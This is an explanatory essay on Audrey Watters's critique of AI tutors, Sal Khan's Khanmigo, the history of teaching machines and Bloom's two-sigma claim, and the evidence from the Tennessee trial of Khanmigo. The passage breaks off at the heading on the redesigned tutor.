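# Audrey Watters on generative AI and AI tutors in schools

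## Audrey Watters, Sal Khan and the promise of a chatbot tutor

Audrey Watters is a writer and critic of education technology, or ed-tech, meaning the products that companies and nonprofits sell or give to schools and students, and the industry that makes them. Sal Khan founded Khan Academy, a nonprofit whose online lessons tens of millions of people have used. Since 2023 he has promoted AI tutors, which are chatbots set up to coach students. They run on language models, the kind of text-generating software behind ChatGPT. Khan Academy's own AI tutor is Khanmigo.

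The new product is based on personalized learning, the older idea that software should fit the pace and content of lessons to each student. Khan thinks language models have finally made this possible for every child, but Watters thinks the industry has been promising it for about a century and that schools should feel free to say no.

### From Hack Education to Second Breakfast

Watters started the blog Hack Education in June 2010, soon after becoming a technology journalist. She writes in *Hack Education* that she was frustrated by how little attention the technology and education press paid to education technology, and that she wanted a publication free of advertising and investors' influence. She had taught for years as a graduate student and had left her doctorate with a few chapters of her dissertation unfinished. When Oregon State University (2016) profiled her, she was still turning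 down ads and consulting work.

So she had nothing to sell to schools, but she was never a neutral observer, which matters to anyone using her work as evidence. One of the blog's best-known pieces is a list of the hundred worst ed-tech debacles of the 2010s. In the introduction, she told readers who wanted success stories that it wasn't her job to supply them.

Her books include *Claim Your Domain*, which argues that students should control their own digital work, and four collections of talks, beginning with *The Monsters of Education Technology* (2014). Her most substantial book is *Teaching Machines* (MIT Press, 2021), a history of the mechanical devices that psychologists built to automate instruction long before the personal computer.

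By the time it came out, she had largely stopped following the industry. Her son Isaiah died of an opioid overdose in May 2020, early in the pandemic, when everyone wanted to discuss what remote schooling would do for ed-tech. Watters writes on her website that she could not face repeating criticisms she had been making for years.

Desmos, the maker of a free online graphing calculator, had long been Watters's answer when people asked whether she liked any ed-tech. In June 2022 she announced that she no longer had an answer, because Amplify had bought the curriculum half of the business. In the same essay, *So Long and Thanks for All the Fish* (Watters, 2022), she formally gave up her role as ed-tech's "Cassandra", after the prophet of Greek myth whom nobody believed. Her reasons for liking Desmos show that she does not object to computers in classrooms as such. Children made art with the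 calculator and argued with one another about mathematics, while most of the industry was selling speed, efficiency and automated grading.

OpenAI released ChatGPT five months later. By then Watters was training for a half marathon and studying to become a personal trainer. She also had the beginnings of a new writing project, which she said in *Training Week 8 I Think* (2023) would still involve technology and behaviorism, the school of psychology that explains learning as behavior shaped by its consequences. *Training Week 11* (2023) contains one of her earliest comments on ChatGPT, dated 30 January 2023. Several people had asked what she thought about it and the future of education, and she replied, "I don't."

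Forecasts that ChatGPT would end writing reminded Watters of earlier predictions that MOOCs (online university courses open to anyone) would end college and that IBM's Watson would remake medicine. She worried more about powerful people who "seem to prefer it when students are more robotic" than about cheating or robots outperforming students.

Her other remarks that spring were brief. In April, Watters (2023) wrote angrily in *Week in Review* that the text used to train chatbots apparently included her two sites. In May, in *What's Good?*, she judged AI "just not that good" and warned that corporations would use it to cut jobs regardless of its quality. Her judgement of its quality has dated badly, since language models have improved enormously, but her worry about robotic students never depended on that judgement.

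Watters launched Second Breakfast, her newsletter about food and fitness technology, on 11 June 2023, which would have been Isaiah's thirtieth birthday. In *Welcome to Second Breakfast*, she promised essays on the fitness tracker, the business of blood tests and the history of breakfast, and traced the science behind much of this to the early twentieth-century decades that also produced ed-tech. She also began asking readers for $6 a month. When a survey showed that many of them missed Hack Education, Watters (2024), in *The Longevity Hustle (and Plans for Second Breakfast in 2024)*, conceded only that she might "maybe occasionally" write about education.

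Watters announced her return on 5 October 2024. She gives several reasons in *The Return* (Watters, 2024). She believed that events had proved her right about nearly every startup she had warned against, and the industry was now selling AI with the same enthusiasm. Some recent blog posts on education had alarmed her. She also admitted that becoming an expert in a new field had proved as hard as becoming an athlete after fifty, and that ed-tech was the field she knew. She had begun a book of essays on AI and education.

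Watters' newsletter, *Second Breakfast*, changed subject when she returned to writing about machines said to improve thinking. In *About Second Breakfast*, she says she was "dragged back" to the topic and tells subscribers that their money pays for her "to refuse AI". By November 2026 the newsletter's site carried the motto "Ed-Tech Criticism. AI Refusal." By refusal she means declining to use or buy a technology, which she considers a legitimate choice.

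### What Khan promised

Khan was working at a hedge fund when he began recording mathematics videos for young cousins he tutored, according to CBS News' *Sal Khan wants an AI tutor for every student*, and he later left finance to found Khan Academy with money from donors including Bill Gates. The videos reached a vast audience, but viewers could not ask follow-up questions as his cousins had, as Big Think's *Khan Academy’s founder on how AI can supercharge “mastery learning”* points out, and the site's exercises accepted only a number or a multiple-choice answer.

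In the summer of 2022 OpenAI gave Khan early access to the model it later released as GPT-4. Khan had not expected generative AI to matter to his organization, but the new model changed his mind. He told an audience at the Computer History Museum, in *Sal Khan on AI + Education* (2025), that early ChatGPT was "just not very good", which is close to what Watters was saying in May 2023.

Sal Khan made the promise public in a 2023 TED talk, saying that AI was about to bring probably the biggest positive transformation in the history of education, because every student in the world would get an "artificially intelligent but amazing personal tutor". He cited the psychologist Benjamin Bloom, who reported in 1984 that tutored students scored far above students in an ordinary class. By late May Khan was making the case on PBS, where *Personalized AI Tutors?* (2023) introduced him with the same forecast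 of a historic transformation.

Khan described the tutor more fully in *Brave New Words* (2024), subtitled *How AI Will Revolutionize Education (and Why That's a Good Thing)*. His tutor is available at any hour, adapts to the student's level and interests, and gives feedback at once rather than days later. Students can question a simulated historical figure or a character from a novel about their motives, and an assessment might become a conversation or a role-play. Bailey and Warner, in *AI Tutors*, debated whether any of this was likely. Bailey, who endorses the vision, emphasizes teaching each student at their own pace so that they master a concept more thoroughly than they could in a class moving together.

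Cardoso-Silva, who reviewed the book for the London School of Economics and shares much of Khan's enthusiasm, found that it has little on what general-purpose chatbots might do to schools. Khan's plan works if students, teachers and parents all use the same platform, or at least tools with the same safeguards. But students also have chatbots on their phones and in their search engines that companies did not design to teach. The omission seems serious, because a tired student whose AI tutor holds back the answer can get it from one of these chatbots instead.

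Khanmigo reached a wider public in December 2024, when the CBS program *60 Minutes* visited a high school in Hobart, Indiana. Khan Academy was then piloting the tutor in grades 3 to 12 in 266 American school districts. Students were using a text chatbot, but in the same program Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, demonstrated a far more impressive tutor that they did not yet have. The model watched through a camera as the reporter Anderson Cooper drew organs on a blackboard, and commented on where he had put them. Khan hoped to add this to Khanmigo within two or three years.

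### How the first Khanmigo worked

Khan Academy used OpenAI's model instead of training its own, and told it in ordinary English how to behave. In *Can an AI-Powered Tutor Produce Meaningful Results?*, Hess (2025) interviewed Kristen DiCerbo, the organization's chief learning officer, about the first experiments. The staff typed an instruction that began "You are a Socratic tutor. I am a student" and asked the model to lead the student to the answer without giving it away. "Socratic" here means teaching by questions. With that instruction, the model began to do some of what a good tutor does instead of answering outright.

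Getting it to do so every time was harder. A language model can respond differently to the same instruction on each run, so the team had to run each instruction many times and check the results. The model also ignored parts of instructions at random when they passed a certain length. The work took about seven months, from the first prototypes in September 2022 to the launch in March 2023.

Students started the conversations with Khanmigo. Education Week (2023) reported that students in the pilot asked the bot questions and it helped them work through the problem, usually in a classroom with a teacher present. DiCerbo told LA School Report that students practicing on Khan Academy's exercises used it to get "unstuck".

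In a typical exchange from the *60 Minutes* report, Abigail Rinas, a chemistry student at Hobart, asked Khanmigo for examples of types of acids. Khanmigo listed some, then asked if she could think of household items that might contain acid. To reply, she had to apply what she had just read to things she knew, a small task that a search engine would not have required. Rinas thought the point was to make sure she understood the information as well as receiving it.

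Khanmigo did supply the facts in that case, since nobody can reason their way to a list of acids. But if a student asks for the value of *x* in 3*x* + 5 = 20, the Socratic instruction calls for a question in reply, such as what to do with the 5. When Khanmigo arrived at Hobart in 2023, Khan Academy's staff invited students to try to break it, and some tried to trick it into giving them answers.

The first version also worked only from what the student typed, a limit that the television demonstration made easy to forget. DiCerbo told Hess in July 2025 that Khan Academy had only just added the ability to discuss an image, which matters in geometry, and that students could not yet work with the tutor on a scratchpad. In May 2024, Khan had made a video with his son showing a tutor that could see a student's drawings. He later acknowledged in *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About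 AI* that models were only beginning to make this practical outside a demonstration.

Watters had meanwhile written about what tutoring by questions involves, though she was discussing the gym. In an essay that Belshaw quotes at length in *'Personalisation' is something that humans do*, she compares her strength coach with a fitness app. She can ask the coach why she has to do an exercise she hates, and the coach explains, asks what is wrong that day, and offers alternatives. Watters concludes that instruction becomes personal "by humans asking each other questions", not by collecting data.

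Khan could accept most of that description, and a chatbot that asks questions addresses part of the complaint. A student can ask Khanmigo why a step is necessary and get a reply, which Watters could not do with her app. But her coach had chosen the exercise after watching her squat and seeing which muscles were weak. The first version of Khanmigo could not watch students work, so it had to rely on their words, and students who are lost often cannot say where they got lost.

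### Teachers and the price of a tutor

Khan has consistently said that AI will help teachers, not replace them. On *60 Minutes* he called teaching one of the safest jobs if it adapts, and said he wanted his own children to have a teacher in the room. He mostly has in mind help with work outside the lesson. Sarah Robertson, a former English teacher who joined Khan Academy, used to allow ten minutes for each of her 100 students' essays, so one round of comments on first drafts took about 17 hours. Khanmigo returned comments on one essay in under two minutes. Melissa Higgason, a chemistry teacher at Hobart, got a plan for a four-day course in minutes instead of the week she would have needed. Teachers can also read students' conversations, and Higgason used them to decide who most needed her time.

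Watters does not believe it will end there. On her website she describes AI tutoring as one of a series of "very old and dangerous plans to replace teachers". Little in Khan's own statements supports that reading of him. But he does not write school budgets, so his assurance cannot settle the matter. A district short of money may see a cheap tutor as a reason to hire fewer people.

Khanmigo's low price is also the best argument on Khan's side. At the time of the *60 Minutes* report, it was free for American teachers and cost districts $15 per student per year, less than most private tutors charge for an hour. For a family that cannot afford a tutor, the realistic alternative in the evening is usually no help at all, so the chatbot can be worth having even if it is worse than a skilled human tutor. Some Hobart students said they used it for questions they were uncomfortable asking in class.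 DiCerbo heard similar enthusiasm about its use by students still learning English, who could get explanations in their first language.

Watters asks who is responsible for this shortage. In *The Return*, she mourns the loss of any political or financial commitment to public education. From that position, a $15 tutor looks like a way for the public to avoid paying for teachers. Her argument is about what schools deserve, so it would stand even if the tutor worked. Khan himself has grown more cautious about whether it does. In *Why Sal Khan’t*, Mishra (2026) quotes Khan's admission that Khanmigo was "a non-event" for most students.

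When that admission appeared in April 2026, Watters reminded readers in *And I Would Have Gotten Away With It Too* that Khan had forecast a revolution in personalized learning before he forecast one in AI. *Broken Record* presents the two arguments on which her case rests. The first is that the AI tutor is an old idea that the industry has already sold as intelligent tutoring, adaptive learning and personalized learning. The second is that people who call AI in schools inevitable are shutting down a debate about whether schools should have it.

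## The historical argument that AI tutors repeat the teaching machine

Watters argues that inventors and companies have promised for a century to build a machine that would teach each child individually, and that every one of them fell short. She argues that the reasons they failed still apply, which suggests that AI tutors will probably fall short too. Watters puts the conclusion more strongly in *The Broken Record* (2026), a newsletter that the National Education Policy Center republished, where she calls the odds of success "non-existent".

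### A hundred years of the same promise

The earliest machine in Watters' book *Teaching Machines* is the "Automatic Teacher", built in 1924 by Sidney Pressey, a psychologist who had profited from standardized tests. It showed a student multiple-choice questions and recorded the answers. Pressey thought that a machine able to give and grade a test could also teach, as Watters explains in *Can the Classroom Ever Be Automated?*, an interview in the MIT Press Reader.

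Three decades later the behaviorist B. F. Skinner visited his daughter's classroom, disliked what he saw and built his own teaching machine. He wrote its lessons as programmed instruction, small steps that each had a question and immediate feedback. Skinner often told the classroom story, and Watters says in EDUCAUSE's *Audrey Watters on the History of Personalized Learning* that she could picture it as a TED talk.

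Computers brought the promise closer to its present form. In a 2025 keynote, *I'm Sorry. There's Been a Misunderstanding*, Watters cited a 1966 forecast by Patrick Suppes, a Stanford philosopher who pioneered teaching by computer. Suppes expected that within a few years millions of schoolchildren would have "the personal services of a tutor as well-informed and responsive as Aristotle". Khan made a very similar promise in his TED talk.

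Watters complains in *Broken Record*, her newsletter of 1 May 2026, that the names have since changed faster than the idea. MOOCs belong to the same history. In 2012, John Hennessy, then president of Stanford, predicted a "tsunami" in education. At a Stanford summit on AI and education in early 2026, he asked whether anyone remembered the MOOC revolution and could explain how this time would differ. Watters writes that the panelists seemed to agree that the revolution had now arrived.

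She had made a similar complaint about *60 Minutes*, which had featured Khan about a decade before its Khanmigo report. She objected that Anderson Cooper never asked Khan what he had learned in between or how Khan Academy had changed. The complaint is fair. Khan could have answered with the studies of his older exercises that he often cites, but viewers would also have heard how few students used this kind of software as its makers recommended.

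Khan's history of schooling hardly allows for such questions. In *Sal Khan and AI Reimagined Schools*, Nancy Bailey (2025) quotes the passage of *Teaching Machines* in which Watters attacks Khan's claim that American schools have been "static to the present day". Watters cites desegregation, the 1975 law on educating disabled children, the New Math and many other changes. If schools had not changed since the 1890s, nobody would have tried teaching machines in them, and there would be no failures to explain.

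### One equation on two machines

In a lesson of Skinner's kind on solving 3*x* + 5 = 20, a window in the machine might show "Subtract 5 from both sides: 3*x* = ___". The student writes an answer, then uncovers the correct one, 15, and compares. The next step asks for *x*. Skinner wanted steps so small that students would seldom make mistakes.

Suppose a student solving 3*x* + 5 = 20 adds 5 to the right side instead of subtracting it, and writes 25. The teaching machine shows her that the answer was 15, but it cannot tell her why, because every word of the lesson was written in advance. If she types 3*x* = 25 to a chatbot tutor, it can recognize the likely slip and ask what would cancel the +5. She can argue back, or ask why both sides have to change at all.

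That is a large difference, and Watters tends to pass over it. But AI tutors do resemble teaching machines. With both, a child works alone with a device at her own pace, taking short steps towards an answer that someone else chose and getting feedback at each one. The older machine was less demanding in one respect, because it always presented the next question, whereas students had to start the conversation with the first version of Khanmigo.

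### Why Pressey and Skinner failed

Watters' book attributes the failures mostly to business. Pressey tried to sell a labor-saving machine as the Great Depression began, when, Watters says, people rightly preferred to invest in people. Skinner started before Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose 1957 launch brought federal money into American schools, and he could not persuade manufacturers that teaching machines would be very profitable. The company he worked with, Rheem, is now known for water heaters. He also insisted on his own exacting version of the science, while several of his less strict students made more money from their own machines.

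By the 1970s many Americans had come to distrust anything that looked like behavioral control, which Watters attributes more to the film *A Clockwork Orange* than to Noam Chomsky's attacks on Skinner. Another problem she mentions is that the first children to use the machines were delighted with them but bored about three weeks later.

A review in the magazine *Comment* adds poor design to the list of causes. The reviewer calls Watters a secular prophet but finds the book repetitive in places because of its archival detail. Others liked the tone less. Watters told EDUCAUSE that Michael Horn, a prominent advocate of technology in schools, had written in a review that she positions herself as "snarky". Her treatment of Skinner is kinder than that description suggests, and she tried hard not to make him a villain.

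Watters argues in the book that the machines were "a harbinger", not a "flash-in-the-pan". Her interviewer at the MIT Press Reader pointed out that programmed instruction outlasted the machines and spread to textbooks, corporate training and military teaching. In reply, Watters brought up the multiple-choice test, which schools adopted because it is easy to grade. She thinks it has reduced much of education to choosing from four options. *Comment*'s reviewer describes the connection she draws between Skinner's "behavioral engineering" and the "behavioral design" of modern software.

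This history supports the forecast about AI tutors less than it first appears to. The causes of the teaching machine's failure included the Depression, the timing of Sputnik and Skinner's stubbornness, which were particular to their time, and AI companies do not lack investors. None of these causes shows that children failed to learn from the machines. Watters herself told EDUCAUSE that proof of effectiveness does not drive ed-tech adoption, and if she is right, a machine's poor sales are poor evidence that children could not learn from it.

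Watters's claim that ed-tech's revolution "always" fails is also in some tension with the rest of her thinking. *Comment*'s reviewer names contingency as her central idea, meaning that nothing in the history of technology had to happen.

### The causes Watters thinks still apply

Her better case for expecting a repeat is based on how schools acquire technology. In *Who Is Ed-Tech For?* (2026), Watters writes that companies rarely design ed-tech for students and teachers, who are also rarely the buyers. She had been thinking about the Salamanca school district in New York, which bought a "lifelike" robot teacher from a company that used to sell sex robots and companion robots. She wondered who was in the meeting where someone pitched it.

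The explanation is plausible, because a company can sell a superintendent a product that bores children. But children don't choose their textbooks either, and some textbooks are good. The explanation also fits chatbots badly, because students started using ChatGPT on their own. When Anthropic released Claude for Teachers in 2026 and marketed it directly to teachers, Watters objected that this bypassed school districts and left teachers responsible for protecting students' data. She concluded that the product works only for the company. Her objection may be sound, but it is different from the claim that teachers have no part in the choice.

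Watters' other explanation is that the industry misunderstands learning. She told EDUCAUSE that Americans like the idea that "my education should be about me", and that personalized learning fits it. Makers of ed-tech also treat teachers, most of them women, as too emotional and subjective, and as an obstacle to efficiency. In *The Blackboard Way of Knowledge* (2026), a talk at Princeton, Watters said that companies have sold personalization "at the expense of dialogue, discussion, community". Dan Meyer, a mathematics educator she quotes in *The Broken Record*, compares such products to a bell jar placed over the student, with the technology inside and everyone else outside.

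Watters's current example is Alpha School, an American chain of private schools. It sells "2 hour learning", in which software takes children through academic subjects quickly, leaving the rest of the day free. She describes it as a successor to AltSchool, Summit Learning and Rocketship, which shared the idea and, she says, many of the same backers. When the news site 404 Media reported that Alpha's AI-written lessons contained garbled nonsense, Watters praised the reporting but was disappointed that the reporter never asked why a school should want learning to be fast.

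She then quotes Michael Pershan, another mathematics educator, who grants that Alpha's methods might be all a student needs to do very well on the SAT. But he worries that children would learn to treat mathematics and novels as chores to get through. This objection applies even if the software works, and better software could make it more pressing. Watters often does not separate it from her prediction that AI tutors won't work, though a reader can accept either without the other.

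### Bloom's two sigmas

Promises about AI tutors usually include a figure for learning gains, which Khan takes from Benjamin Bloom's 1984 essay "The 2 Sigma Problem". A sigma is a standard deviation (SD), the unit in which researchers report learning gains. A gain of 0.1 SD moves an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Bloom claimed that tutoring raised scores by 2 SDs, enough to move that student to the 98th. Watters calls his findings "highly questionable" and "utterly un-replicated".

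Paul von Hippel, a professor at the University of Texas, reviewed the original experiments in *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (Education Next, 2024). Bloom's figure came from two of his doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. They randomly assigned children in grades 4, 5 and 8 to ordinary whole-class teaching, to tutoring, or to "mastery learning", which combined class teaching with extra quizzes and feedback. The younger children studied probability and the older ones cartography, topics the researchers chose because they were new to the students. After three weeks, the tutored children outscored the ordinary classes by about two standard deviations.

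But the tutored children also got extra quizzes and instruction. Any tutored child who scored below 80 percent on a quiz, or 90 percent in Burke's study, received corrections and then took a second quiz that the ordinary classes did not take. In Burke's study this came to about an hour of extra instruction a week. Children in the mastery-learning group had the quizzes and feedback without a tutor, and they outscored the ordinary classes by 1.1 SD. That leaves about 0.9 SD for the tutoring itself, on a narrow test of three weeks' work. In other researchers' studies, tutoring produced average gains of 0.84 SD on narrow tests of this sort but only 0.27 SD on standardized ones.

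The tutoring was not always one-to-one, either. No More Marking's *Bloom's famous 2 sigma tutoring paper is incredibly misleading* points out that one of the studies ran short of undergraduate tutors and, in two grades, put children in groups of three.

Watters is largely right that Bloom's two-sigma result has not been replicated. A 1982 review of 65 tutoring studies found an average gain of 0.33 SD, and a 2020 review of 96 randomized studies found an average of 0.37 SD. No study in the 2020 review reached two sigmas. One in the 1982 review did, a 1972 dissertation with 32 students, but it came before Bloom's experiments and so cannot count as a replication of them. Still, "highly questionable" is harsher than the evidence warrants. Von Hippel expected to find shoddy work but concluded that Bloom's experiments were small and nicely designed. Bloom mistakenly credited tutoring in general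 with the result of one unusually rich program.

Tutoring is effective even though the two-sigma claim does not hold up. Most educational programs produce gains of 0.1 SD or less, so a third of an SD is a very good result. Saga Education, whose trained tutors work with two students at a time for 45 minutes a day, raised mathematics scores in Chicago by 0.16 to 0.37 SD, at a cost of $3,500 to $4,300 per student per year. By comparison, a $15 chatbot that raised scores by even 0.1 SD would be a bargain. But that gain would be a twentieth of what the two-sigma claim leads people to expect, and Watters could fairly call it a broken promise.

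Khan still cites Bloom, and told the newsletter *When You Wonder* that Bloom had made "a solid argument" for a gain of two standard deviations from tutoring. It would have been more honest to aim for a third of a standard deviation, which is still hard to achieve.

### Did the older software fail?

Before chatbots, companies and researchers who built tutoring software made claims as large as Khan's. Albert Corbett of Carnegie Mellon University wrote in 2001 that computer tutors were "solving the two sigma problem". The tutors did not solve it, but that doesn't mean they taught nothing.

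After saying that Khanmigo was a non-event for a lot of students, Khan wrote that Khan Academy's older platform works and that decades of independent data prove it. In *When You Wonder*, he wrote that students who practiced 30 to 60 minutes a week progressed 20 to 40 percent faster over a year.

Warner draws on an article by Laurence Holt, who found studies of several online mathematics programs showing large gains for students who used them as recommended. For Khan Academy, the gain was equivalent to several months of extra schooling. But only about 5 percent of students used the programs that way. Holt compared the programs to a drug that 95 of 100 patients don't take as prescribed.

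Some of the benefit may also come from the students themselves, since children who reliably do the recommended practice are likely to be conscientious and might have pulled ahead with a good workbook. Even if the software caused the whole benefit, the effect on a whole school is small. If 5 percent of students gained 0.3 SD and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would be 0.015 SD, too small for a teacher to notice.

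So "failed" reasonably describes what this software did for the average student, but it is misleading about what the software could do for a student who used it. Bloom's experiments even lend the teaching machine some support. More than half of his famous effect appeared in classes that had no tutors, only regular quizzes with prompt correction, which Skinner's machine also provided. Children learn more, however, when the correction addresses the idea they have misunderstood than when it only marks them right or wrong, and Skinner's machine could do little more than mark answers. A chatbot can explain, which is a reason to expect more from it than from its predecessors.

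Watters has recently complicated this argument herself. In *Move Slow, Remake Things* (Watters, 2026), she recalls the historian Larry Cuban's finding in *Oversold and Underused* that computers had changed teaching very little. She writes that one could still say ed-tech has not lived up to the hype, but that it has undeniably changed education. Her examples include the surveillance of students and computer-based testing, which led schools to provide a computer for every student. She returns most often to the learning management system, the software schools use to hand out and collect work. Students and teachers loathed it, but many colleges now cannot function when it goes down. On this view, AI tutors could disappoint everyone and still end up in every classroom.

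### Whether language models are different

John Bailey, who supports Khan in the exchange with Warner, does not dispute the history. He compares teachers to Charlie Brown in *Peanuts*, running up yet again to kick a football that Lucy will pull away. But he thinks this time is different because books and the internet gave people information they still had to interpret themselves, whereas a language model can apply expertise to a particular student's problem. It can read a photographed textbook page and change its tone when a student sounds frustrated. In 2024, Bailey warned skeptics against judging the technology by its current limits because the models were improving quickly.

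He was right about that. Warner had called language models automatic syntax generators, incapable of the judgement a teacher uses to work out why a student got an answer wrong, and this part of his argument has not held up. Watters has not changed her view much either. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026), a talk she gave that November, she asked whether AI now works as advertised and answered, "Um no. It is not." She has a case if she means the advertising about schools, but if she means the models themselves, she ignores how much they have improved.

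Warner's more durable point is that the main obstacle has always been getting students to do the work, not the technology's capability. He describes personalized learning as a loop: place the student on a map of skills, choose a suitable exercise, make the student do it, measure the result and repeat. Designers have focused most of their ingenuity on choosing and measuring rather than on getting the student to do the exercise. Satya Nitta, who led IBM's attempt to build a tutor on Watson, said afterwards that his team had missed the importance of engagement. When Gallup asked students what had excited them about learning, 60 percent mentioned a teacher who made the subject interesting and 23 percent a lesson that used technology.

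The history supports Warner here, from the children who tired of teaching machines in three weeks to Holt's 95 percent. Still, the two obstacles are connected. Some students abandoned the older programs because they were dull and could not answer questions, and a tutor that can answer might keep them longer. The history of Skinner's machine cannot rule this out, because students could not talk to it.

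Precedent can set expectations. After this many disappointments, a school board should assume that the next product billed as revolutionary will help a little, mostly the students who would have practiced anyway, until its makers produce evidence to the contrary. *Comment*'s reviewer draws a similar lesson from the book, that the burden of proof is on new technology.

Earlier failures don't prove that AI tutors cannot succeed. Watters chose her cases because they failed, and the cases aren't independent, since later entrepreneurs often copied earlier ones. Sebastian Thrun, who founded the online course company Udacity, told Watters that a TED talk by Salman Khan had inspired him. Ideas can also fail for decades and then succeed once a missing part becomes available. AT&T's picture phone failed in the 1960s, but video calls are now ordinary. Open conversation might be the part that teaching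 machines lacked. Testing this would require measuring how many students talk to the tutor when they don't have to, and for how long.

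## What happened when schools used Khanmigo

Most students with access to Khanmigo made little or no use of it. Khan Academy counted more than 221,200 users in the 2023–24 school year, and by 2026 the tutor had logged over 108 million interactions. But Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reports that only around 15 percent of students with access "engage with it". The post does not define engagement, so the 15 percent may not all be regular users, and a minority of heavy users could account for much of the 108 million.

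Khan offered an explanation in the April 2026 interview with the news site Chalkbeat where he called Khanmigo a non-event for many students. He compared the chatbot to a tutor who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for students to ask for help, and said, "Some will; most won't." WSB-TV also ran the interview, under the title *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*.

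Kristen Musall, who teaches geometry at Hobart High School, where *60 Minutes* had filmed, tried Khanmigo and gave it up. Her students found it frustrating because it sometimes made mistakes and wouldn't give them the answer. Hobart's superintendent, Peggy Buffington, was happier with it and thought students had become much better at asking it questions. Musall said administrators in her school were keener on Khanmigo than teachers, which fits Watters' argument that the people who buy ed-tech are rarely the ones who use it.

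### Who gets the blame

Watters responded on 10 April, the day after the interview appeared. She wrote that whenever an ed-tech revolution fails, teachers get the blame for using the product wrongly, then students do, and finally the company builds the product into software that people already have to use.

Khan did put some of the responsibility on teachers. Meyer, in *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors*, quotes his earlier remark that they "need to figure out ways to engage them more". DiCerbo told Chalkbeat that students "aren't great at asking questions well". Watters took this as blaming the children. It can also be read as an admission that Khan Academy had designed a tutor for students who already knew what to ask. Khan Academy responded by changing the tutor.

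Watters was right that Khan Academy would build Khanmigo into its site. Meyer describes how it began as a small icon in the corner of the page, then became an icon that expanded a second after the page loaded, and finally a chatbot that was always on. Watters summed up the company's attitude as "Don't want it? *Too bad.*" That is partly unfair, because schools can switch the tutor off, but a student whose school leaves it on has less choice.

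In the same newsletter, she claimed that no research has found that asking AI the right kind of questions gets better answers, "let alone better learning". She is wrong about the answers, since Khan Academy made Khanmigo by finding instructions that got better tutoring out of OpenAI's model.

Her claim about learning is closer to the truth but still too strong. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study of programming classes by Lehmann and colleagues, in which students who asked a chatbot for explanations tended to learn more, while those who asked for solutions did not. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, Stanford AI Hub for Education, 2026) describes an experiment with 179 undergraduates in which ChatGPT helped most when students were good at prompting it and checking its output. Neither study shows that teaching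 children to ask better questions would help them learn more, because the researchers did not randomly assign which students had that skill.

### The Tennessee trial

The best evidence on Khanmigo comes from a trial by the economists Oreopoulos and Low (2026), reported in *One Click Away*. They followed 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, for two school years, from 2024 to 2026. Students who are behind in mathematics attend a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades, and students in those grades spent the sessions on Khan Academy, where they could open Khanmigo with one click. Khan Academy used each student's latest test scores to set exercises at the right level.

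The other grades continued with their usual remedial lessons. Four schools used only software in these lessons, ten combined it with other work such as worksheets and small-group teaching, and four used no software. The trial therefore compared Khan Academy and Khanmigo with a mix of ordinary teaching and rival programs such as IXL and Zearn.

With time set aside and a teacher in the room, students averaged about 30 minutes of practice a week, far more than is usual when such programs are voluntary. Those still in the remedial program averaged 45 minutes in the second year.

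For the second year, Oreopoulos and Low matched the messages of 563 students to records of their exercises. Nearly all of them, 96 percent, had written to Khanmigo at some point, but the median student did so on about one practice day in three. A tutor ought to be most useful after a mistake, yet of the exercise sessions that included one, the median student wrote to Khanmigo in just 17 percent.

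Most of the messages contained little mathematics. About 39 percent were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, and 24 percent were clicks on suggested prompts. Another 13 percent were replies such as "idk" or requests for the answer, and 9 percent were off-task, including a request for an essay on the history of pizza. Only 14.5 percent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The bare answers are hard to interpret, since a tutor that teaches by asking small questions will get many short replies even from students who are thinking.

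*Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* (Barshay, 2026) reports that many students tried to get the answer from Khanmigo and largely stopped using it when it refused. This is plausible. One student, for example, told it to give the answer because there was no point redoing a problem already marked wrong. But the message counts alone can't show that students stopped because of the refusals, since some may never have wanted to discuss their mistakes with anyone.

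### How much students gained

Students in the Khan Academy grades gained about 0.06 SD a year more than the others. The difference was 0.02 SD in the first year, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.08 SD in the second.

These averages include students who had stopped using the program because they had improved enough to leave the remedial sessions. By the end, about two in five had left. Oreopoulos and Low adjusted the second-year result for this and estimated that a full year of participation produced a gain of 0.14 SD. That would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The students in the trial started roughly two-thirds of an SD behind their grade, so they would move from about the 25th percentile to the 30th.

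A gain of 0.14 SD is a fourteenth of the two-sigma claim, so Watters can reasonably say it is no revolution. But she wrote in April that Khan's product "sucks", which is hard to reconcile with a program that did better than the worksheets, teaching and software these schools already had. The $15 license was the only extra cost, because the district was already staffing the sessions.

### Whether Khanmigo contributed

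The trial cannot show how much of this gain, if any, came from Khanmigo, because every student in the chosen grades got Khan Academy and Khanmigo together. To isolate the tutor's effect, the researchers would have needed another group using Khan Academy without Khanmigo.

They relied instead on a comparison with earlier work. Eames and colleagues had studied Khan Academy practice without Khanmigo and estimated an average gain of about 0.0047 SD per hour, and 0.0086 SD in the classrooms that used the time best. The Tennessee gain of 0.0072 SD per hour falls between these figures, so practice alone could explain all of it. However, the margin of error on the Tennessee figure runs from about zero to twice that figure, so the comparison could easily miss a small contribution from Khanmigo.

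Barshay's conclusion that the tutor "didn't add anything" is therefore stronger than the trial supports. A large contribution is still unlikely, because the typical student consulted the tutor after about one mistake in six, which gave it few chances to raise scores. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is "ready to go" for a keen student who wants a good tutor, but that most students don't use it that way.

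In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan called the outcome "a genuinely strong result" and conceded that students had used Khanmigo infrequently. He fairly pointed out that most of the schools used other ed-tech in the comparison grades, which made those grades harder to outperform.

Khan is less careful with the 0.14 SD figure, which he prefers to the lower averages. He describes it as the gain among students who stayed in the program for the whole second year. Oreopoulos and Low avoided comparing only those students, because the most successful students had left the program. They calculated the figure from the results of everyone assigned to the program, and it will be too high if students kept benefiting after they left.

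### The redesigned tutor

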